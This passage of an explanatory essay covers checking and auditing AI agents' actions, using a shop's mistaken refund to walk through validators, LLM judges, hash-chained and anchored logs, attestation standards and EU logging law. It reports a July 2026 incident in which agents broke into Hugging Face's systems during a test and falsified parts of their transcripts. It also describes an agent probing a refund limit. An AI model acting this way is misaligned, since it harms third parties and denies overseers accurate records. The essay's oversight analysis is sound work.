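Gurram's data support this objection. Gurram re-ran four OpenAI models as judges with four differently worded prompts. Across 17 configurations, agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A panel of three model judges also missed most of the damage from the wrong arguments. It found a 2.5-point increase in wrong outcomes on the 1,085 pairs where the validator found a 22-point increase.

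But the judges' reference for a task might be only "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the correct temperature. The human annotators had the same references, and they made mistakes too. Gurram's validator disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram checked these against the correct tool results and found that they supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two ambiguous. Access to the right data seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model did the judging. A judge that also received the shop's order data would probably do better than Gurram's did.

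The shop can narrow the judge's job further by giving a second model only the customer's messages and asking which item she wants refunded, with "kettle", "lamp" and "unclear" as the possible answers. Ordinary code would compare the answer with `item`. For the mistaken lamp refund, the judge should answer "kettle", and the code would hold the payment. The judge still has to interpret the messages, but only to answer one question, and the shop can store the answer alongside the prompt and the model version.

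The judge can still misread a message, and a message that manipulates the agent may manipulate the judge too. The system should therefore hold the payment if the judge finds a mismatch, but shouldn't let a match override any other check.

### ESAA and the missing rejections

In *ESAA* (2026), dos Santos Filho describes a complete system built around such checks. The name stands for Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents. Event sourcing means storing every change in a log that software only adds to, and computing the current state from that log. The design is for agents that write software, which can propose changes but have no direct write access to the project or the log:

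1. An agent returns a JSON object that proposes file changes or reports a problem.
2. The orchestrator, which is ordinary deterministic software, checks the object against a schema and against rules on what an agent may do in that type of task.
3. If the object fails, the orchestrator logs an `output.rejected` event.
4. If it passes, the orchestrator writes the files and adds the events to the log.
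5. The orchestrator rebuilds the project's state from the log and compares its hash with the stored one.

The order within step 4 would matter for refunds. Elsewhere in the paper, dos Santos Filho says that the log entry should come before any irreversible effect, but the pipeline description puts the file changes first. If a shop paid a refund and its system crashed before writing to the log, the log would have no record of the payment. The shop should log the approved refund, pay it, and then log the result.

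The paper reports two case studies. In the first, three coding tools built a landing page in nine tasks, producing 49 log events. According to dos Santos Filho, this run simulated the orchestrator's behaviour. In the second, four agents running different models worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours. They produced 86 events and had finished 31 of 50 tasks at the time of the analysis. Both runs passed the hash comparison, and neither had any rejected outputs.

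The paper reasonably takes the absence of rejections as a sign that the required format kept the agents within the rules. But this doesn't test the validator, since one that accepted everything would also have produced no rejections. The second project's log is even weaker evidence, because it used only five event types and none of them recorded a rejection. It also contains only 30 completions for 31 finished tasks. The missing completion may predate the log, but the paper doesn't say so.

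A shop can test its validator by submitting the five faulty refunds, with payments disconnected, and checking that the right layer rejects each one. It should submit correct refunds as well, since a validator that rejected everything would pass the first test.

*ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a follow-up, applies the design to security reviews of code and adds a useful check for outdated information. The agent must report a task's status with its output, and the orchestrator rejects the output if the reported status is out of date. A refund record could likewise include the refund status that the agent found when it looked up the order. If a colleague has refunded the kettle since then, the mismatch shows that the agent was using old information. *ESAA-Security* includes a testing plan but no results.

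### Logging rejections

To learn from a rejection, the shop should store the agent's original output, the layer and rule that rejected it, the version of the rule, and the data used in the check. The original output matters most for parsing errors, because text that the software can't read has no fields to store. AWS's policy engine logs its decisions to the company's monitoring service, but those logs omit any record that failed at an earlier layer.

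If the agent requests €180.00, then €120.00, then €100.00 for the same coffee machine, it may be searching for the limit. The last request would pass the policy check, so staff can detect the pattern only if the shop has kept the two rejected requests. Rejected requests may contain customers' personal data or an attacker's instructions, so the shop should restrict who can read them and keep them out of the agent's own context.

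### False rejections

A false rejection blocks a refund that the shop should have paid. The customer waits for her €48.00, and the shop may not find out unless she complains. Stricter checks tend to cause more false rejections.

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that withheld an agent's answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that the validator could score. In a comparison run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, fewer than the about 130 expected if the same number of tasks had been picked at random.

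The rule about numbers wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The monitor also did not help detect the altered arguments. The altered calls ran normally, so its rule on tool errors fired about as often with a planted schema-valid error (3.2% of runs) as without one (3.5% of runs on the same tasks).

A shop could estimate its rate of false rejections by having someone review a random sample of rejected refunds each week, with the order and the customer's messages at hand. The reviewer should record which layer was at fault. If the warehouse takes two days to log parcels, for example, the state check will reject refunds for many customers who have done nothing wrong, and the shop can fix this by holding refunds until the parcels are logged.

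### Errors in the rules

Some false rejections come from the rules themselves. AWS's introduction to Cedar aims to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. AWS can also convert rules from plain English, and its example of the same policy says "less than $500", which matches the code. Even with this conversion, someone still has to check which limit the company meant.

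AWS's engine checks new rules for technical faults before accepting them, but a checker given only the rule can't determine whether the company meant the rule to include $500.

Answer keys can also be wrong. For each task, Gurram's benchmark stored a sequence of tool calls as the correct answer. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, this sequence contradicted the question the agent had received, often because the program that generated the task had drawn a second random value instead of reusing the one in the question. The agents' accuracy was 46.8% against the corrected sequences, but would have been 27.5% against the stored ones.

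Faulty rules can also let bad records through. ESAA's schema accepts file changes only if the path begins with `src/` or `.roadmap/`. The path `src/../keys.txt` passes this check, but on most systems the two dots lead back out of `src/`. The schema also accepts changes to the log, which is in `.roadmap/`. ESAA's separate rules for each type of task would have to block both kinds of change. In the follow-up, dos Santos Filho concedes that poor checklists can produce "well-governed but substantively weak audits".

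Testing values on either side of a limit catches many of these mistakes. For the shop's limit of €100.00, the tests should include refunds of €99.99, €100.00 and €100.01, and a negative amount. Someone other than the rule's author should first write the expected answers, working from the shop's written policy. If the author works them out from the code, the tests will repeat the author's mistake.

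## Auditing the records afterwards

Suppose the agent named the lamp in its refund request, a manager approved the request, and the shop paid €48.00. Three weeks later the customer sends the lamp back too. The shop's software refuses the refund because the database already lists the lamp as refunded. The customer replies that she has had only one refund, for the kettle, and the shop's accountant has to find out whether she is right.

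### Reconstructing the lamp refund

The accountant starts from order 1042 and collects every stored entry for the refund. Different programs wrote these entries, so she joins them by the identifiers they share:

| Link | What the shop stored | What joins it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent asks to refund the lamp, 4800 cents, citing `customer-message-3` | Record number `cr-000731` |
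| Validator's verdict | Every check passed; the warehouse had logged a parcel for order 1042 without naming the item | Record number |
| Confirmation | `manager-03` approved at 10:00 | Record number and record hash |
| Execution | The payment code sent 4800 cents in euros | Record hash and idempotency key |
| Effect | The payment company reported €48.00 as paid, and the database marked the lamp as refunded | Idempotency key |

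In the message the agent cited, the customer wrote that they had returned the kettle, so the item was already wrong when the agent made its request. The approval and the payment have the same record hash, so the payment code carried out exactly what the manager approved. Ordinary code built her approval page from the record, so the page must have shown the lamp. No check caught the mistake because, according to the verdict, the warehouse entry didn't list an item to compare.

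The customer is right. The shop should pay her €48.00 for the lamp and correct its books to show that the first refund was for the kettle. The accountant should make the correction in a new record that refers to `cr-000731`, because editing the old one would destroy the evidence of what happened.

With one link missing, she would have been less certain:

| Missing link | What the accountant couldn't tell |
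|---|---|
| Proposal | Whether the agent named the lamp or other software changed the item later |
| Verdict | Whether the checks ran, and what data they used |
| Confirmation | Whether anyone with authority approved the refund |
| Execution | Whether the shop sent the approved request, and how many times |
| Effect | Whether the money was paid, and which item the database marked |

The payment company's statement can't replace the shop's records, because both items cost €48.00.

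### Eight fields in one event

The Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, stores all five links in a single event. It adds three fields about where the action came from:

| Field | What it contains | In the lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | `issue_refund`, lamp, 4800 cents |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that ran, their version and their verdicts | `refund-policy-v12`, allowed |
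| Human approval | The approver, the time and the prompt she saw | `manager-03`, 10:00, the approval page |
| Execution | The exact call that the software sent | 4800 cents in euros |
| Effects | The result, the change or the error | Paid, lamp marked as refunded |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent consumed, with hashes, and whether it was in a test or live environment | The customer's message and the warehouse entry, live |
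| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | The versions running that morning |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that passed on the task, and the authority it gave | Empty |

Because intent and execution are separate fields, an auditor can check whether the agent named the lamp or a bug changed "kettle" to "lamp" on the way to the payment code. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a document, the auditor can use context provenance to look for every later action that drew on it.

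An approver's name in a log is weak evidence if other software could have written it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that live systems store a signature or token that ties the approver to the particular action.

The software can't fill in the effects until the action is over, so even if the shop put everything in one event, it would still need a separate entry written before the payment in case of a crash.

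### Chaining three records

An employee with access to the database could change "lamp" to "kettle" the night before the accountant arrives. A hash chain exposes the edit, because each record contains the hash of the record before it. Here are three entries from the refund, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Record | Content | Previous record's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes refund: lamp, €48.00 | None | 3f9a |
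| 2 | Manager approves | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Shop pays €48.00 | b27c | e051 |

The software computes each record's own hash from its content and the previous hash together:

$$
h_i = H(r_i \parallel h_{i-1})
$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *r* is a record's content, and the two bars join the data on either side.

If the employee changes record 1 to "kettle", its hash becomes, say, 81d4. Record 2 still contains 3f9a, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. He could put 81d4 into record 2, but that changes record 2's own hash, and then record 3 no longer matches.

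The employee can also recompute all three hashes. The chain is then consistent again, and the accountant cannot tell from the log that anything changed. The final hash is no longer e051, but she can detect this only if someone kept a copy of e051 where he could not alter it.

Record 3 is also vulnerable by itself. No later record contains its hash, so he could edit or delete it without breaking a link.

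### Merkle trees and outside anchors

The shop could send its latest hash to the accountant every night. To check one refund against that hash, she would have to recompute the chain through every later record, including other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, remains. For three records, the calculation is:

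$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{12} &= H(h_1 \parallel h_2) \\
h_{33} &= H(h_3 \parallel h_3) \\
\text{root} &= H(h_{12} \parallel h_{33})
\end{aligned}
$$

The third hash has no partner, so the Flight Recorder pairs it with itself. To check record 1, the accountant needs only that record, *h*₂, *h*₃₃ and the root, so she doesn't have to read any other customer's refund. She computes *h*₁ from the record, combines it with *h*₂ and then *h*₃₃, and compares the result with the root. Checking one record takes seven extra hashes in a batch of 100 records and 20 in a batch of a million.

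The Flight Recorder closes a batch, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an epoch, after every 100 events. It then links the batch's Merkle root *M* to the previous batch:

$$
R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})
$$

If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer matches any root that remains.

Anchoring means storing *R* somewhere the operator can't change it. The choice of place determines whom the accountant has to trust:

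| Where the root goes | Whom or what she trusts |
|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the shop | The shop |
| Into a signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Into a transparency log, a public list that only grows | The company that runs the log |
| To a timestamping authority, which signs the root and the time | The authority |
| Onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly | That the blockchain stays available and its entries final |

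Bindschaedler and colleagues favour the blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the two sides don't need to agree on an intermediary beforehand. That advantage matters less to a shop and its own accountant, who can pick a timestamping service together. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such a service may be simpler and cheaper when the auditor is known in advance. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

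The blockchain stores only the root and a pointer to the previous root. If the shop loses the refund record, or won't hand it over, the anchor shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these prices from the fees for 100 transactions on a test network. Smaller batches cost more, but they shorten the time in which an intruder could alter events before they are anchored. At one event per second, batches of 10 would cut that time to ten seconds and raise the price on the low-cost network to $22.95. A shop that makes 100 refunds a day would need a full day to fill a batch of 100, so it should anchor its records at fixed time intervals instead.

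### How the Flight Recorder performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by adding one layer at a time. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often their verifier noticed:

| Layers in use | Edit | Delete | Reorder | Two versions of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
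| Merkle tree added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blockchain anchor added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Schemas did not protect against tampering, no matter how strict they were. With the hash chain, the verifier missed edits and deletions only at the final event of ten, for the same reason that applies to record 3 above.

The last column covers an operator who keeps two logs and, for example, shows the accountant one with a kettle refund and the customer another with a lamp refund. Each log is internally consistent, so only a comparison with an outside copy reveals the difference.

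These percentages follow from how hashes work, so they are little help in estimating how often a real shop would catch an employee. That rate depends on whether anyone runs the verifier and whether the copy it compares against is out of the employee's reach.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain JSON logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues mistakenly describe the totals as the added overhead. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign a transaction. None of this would matter for a refund that waits for a payment company to respond.

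They also planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find them by text search and by field search. When they looked for the safety rule that had evaluated a harmful action, text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. Its precision, the share of results that are correct, was therefore 0.013. When they checked whether another agent had delegated the action, text search returned all 13 delegation events, again with one correct, for a precision of 0.077. Field search returned only the correct event both times, for a precision of 1.0.

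The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the failures and the queries, and the text search looked for words as common as "guardrail". A competent investigator would refine a search that returned 79 results. The baseline was plain JSON logging, not a mature audit product, and the researchers concede that some of the improvement comes from the search software. Still, the accountant would have a similar problem if she searched the shop's chats for "lamp", because she would find every customer who had asked about one.

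Most of the workloads were synthetic. The only real ones were five runs by a coding agent, with 38 events in total, which Bindschaedler and colleagues used only to check the overhead. They didn't compare the blockchain with a working timestamping service or signed digests.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

If an agent pays a refund by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log omits the refund, but every hash in it still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore exclude completeness from the system's goals. A missing batch leaves a gap in the log, but an event missing from within a batch may leave no gap.

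One remedy is to have an outsider keep hashes of the log. *halo-record*, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, stores an agent's actions in a hash chain and can periodically send a witness the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose the witness has stored "731 records, latest hash e051". If the shop then deletes the lamp refund and rebuilds the chain, the log's count and latest hash will no longer match the ones the witness stored.

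The witness can detect the removal of records it has already counted, but not a refund that nobody recorded or one whose record the shop wrote and deleted between two reports. Kuan's documentation calls this a completeness check, which overstates what it covers.

The witness must also be independent of the shop. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, though anyone can run a witness. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, he describes the project's current users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

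A second remedy is hardware attestation. A processor with this feature measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the software can't read. An auditor can compare the measurement with that of a published version. If the shop's payment gateway runs on such a processor, the auditor can check that nobody switched off the recorder inside it without taking the shop's word for it.

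TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to standardise such evidence for AI agents. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over its governance in August from OPAQUE, which developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to its documentation, *TRACE v0.1*, a record identifies the model, the hardware, the measured software and the policy in force. TRACE is a developer preview and may still change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation reports almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts don't measure how many companies use it.

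A TRACE record contains only a count of the tool calls and one hash of the whole transcript. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". But for the lamp refund, the record might show that the approved software ran under the approved policy and made three calls. The accountant would need the shop's transcript to find the word "lamp", and she could use the hash to confirm that the transcript was the original. Attestation of the gateway also doesn't cover a payment made from another computer.

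The third remedy is to start from the payment company's own list of the shop's payments, which the shop can't edit. The accountant can choose payments from that list and look for a commitment record behind each one, which can reveal missing records. If she starts from the shop's log instead, she can confirm that the recorded refunds took place, but she won't find unrecorded ones.

The signed receipts in the Agent Payments Protocol allow a similar comparison for purchases. IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, builds on a ledger that records each interaction as a linked proposal and agreement between the two parties.

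Some actions have no counterparty. If the agent deletes the shop's sales figures, nobody outside the shop will receive a receipt. The shop can compare its database with the state that the log implies, as ESAA does when it replays its events, and look for changes that have no matching record.

I would start with the payment company's list, because the shop already receives it and it covers the refunds that matter most. A witness is easy to add. Attestation makes more sense where an outsider has a strong reason to distrust the operator and the operator runs its own servers.

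### What the logs revealed about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later used both companies' records, and each set contained information missing from the other.

According to ElcomSoft, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had been in its systems, but not which model or operator was behind it. OpenAI identified both five days later. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Kuan told Help Net Security that Hugging Face had found it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. His account is second-hand,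 and he has a logging product to promote.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if investigators find no bulk extraction in the logs they reviewed, data may still have left by a route those logs don't cover. The accountant should be equally careful with a sentence like "the log contains no second refund for the kettle".

OpenAI's records showed who had acted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Hugging Face's first notice had described a single agent, but METR put the number that took part at roughly 700.

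Even with this access, the investigators couldn't recover everything:

- The datasets lacked a small part of the relevant communication and activity. OpenAI provided a broader set after METR pointed out gaps in an earlier one.
- The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so that some of the tool calls shown weren't the ones that ran. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale.
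- METR had to reconstruct the timestamps in its charts, which may contain small errors.
- The transcripts were so long that the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

At first, the investigators also thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. They learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A field like `agent_id` would have prevented this confusion.

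Other evidence existed before anyone recognised what it meant. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it didn't need to stop. The report describes another alert on 5 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A hash chain would have preserved those signals, but someone would still have had to interpret them.

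### The Agent Audit Trail draft

The falsified transcripts are a strong argument against letting an agent keep its own log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with five trust levels. An agent may write its own records at the two lowest levels, but at higher levels separate software, such as the gateway that carries out the agent's tool calls, should write them.

Each record has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the previous record's hash. Another, `record_phase`, shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If a validator rejects the lamp refund, the software must record the rejection before anything runs, because a rejection logged afterwards doesn't prove that the check prevented the payment. In high-risk systems, the software must write one record before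 any payment and another after it.

In a record written before an action, the outcome "success" means that the software allowed the action, but in a record written afterwards it means that the action worked. An accountant who counted successes without checking each record's phase could count one refund twice, or count a payment that failed.

The format also logs hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. In Sharif's example, an agent transfers £500, but the amount is readable only in `cost_estimate`, a field for what an action costs to carry out, and the payee isn't readable anywhere. The lamp refund would appear as a call to `issue_refund` with a hash of its arguments. The shop would need to store the commitment record separately, and the accountant would check that record against the hash.

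Each session has its own chain, which starts with no previous hash. If the shop deleted the whole conversation about the lamp, no other session's chain would break. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, but doesn't require it.

The current revision dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif intends it for the IETF's standards track, but it is still an Internet-Draft. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a competing draft for auditing agents after the fact, ties every record to the identity that the agent uses in its requests.

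### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Article 12 states that such a system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
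- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Among high-risk systems, Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist wrongly presents these as general requirements, as does Sato's summary of the minimum contents. The Act doesn't require hash chains.

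Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Six months would be short for a payment dispute, but tax and accounting rules usually require a shop to keep its payment records for years.

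These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July moved the high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026.

A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since customer refunds aren't on the list. An agent that decided whether the customer could pay for a kettle in instalments might be, because the list includes assessments of people's creditworthiness.

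Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was also still a draft in 2025. Sharif mistakenly lists it as a published 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but the number of that standard is ISO/IEC 5338. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, a vendor that claims its log format satisfies Article 12 is relying on its own reading of the law.

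### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

The refund records contain personal data, and Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives the customer a right to have such data erased in certain cases. The right doesn't cover records the law requires the shop to keep or evidence needed for legal claims. The shop could probably keep the refund record during the dispute, but it might have to delete the chat later. If the chat is in the hash chain, deleting it breaks the next link, just as tampering would.

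Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone record. The software destroys the content but keeps the record's number, time and previous hash. The tombstone also stores the original record's hash, which the next record still contains, so a verifier can accept the break in the hash chain.

The next record's hash covers only the original content, so nothing protects the reason for deletion written on the tombstone. An employee could replace the record of the lamp refund with a tombstone that cites a request the customer never made. The shop could make this harder by adding a record of each erasure to the end of the chain, with a reference to the request.

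Sharif also allows the tombstone to keep a hash of the erased content and claims that nobody can recover the content from it, but this isn't always true of a short record. Someone who knew the other details of the refund could hash the record once with "kettle" and once with "lamp" and see which hash matched. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the content.

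The Flight Recorder avoids tombstones by keeping encrypted content outside the chain, which contains only the content's hash. Each event has its own key, so the shop can give the accountant only the key to the lamp refund. The shop erases an event by destroying its key, which leaves the chain untouched.

In the prototype, however, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch. If the shop deletes only the event's key, the software can derive it again, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to destroy or replace the batch's key material. But the batch key is itself derived from a master secret, so the master secret would have to be destroyed or replaced too. If every record had an independent random key, the shop could erase one refund and keep the other 99 in the batch readable, but it would have to store many more keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that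 whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the operator's retention policy, and whether the remaining metadata still point to a person.
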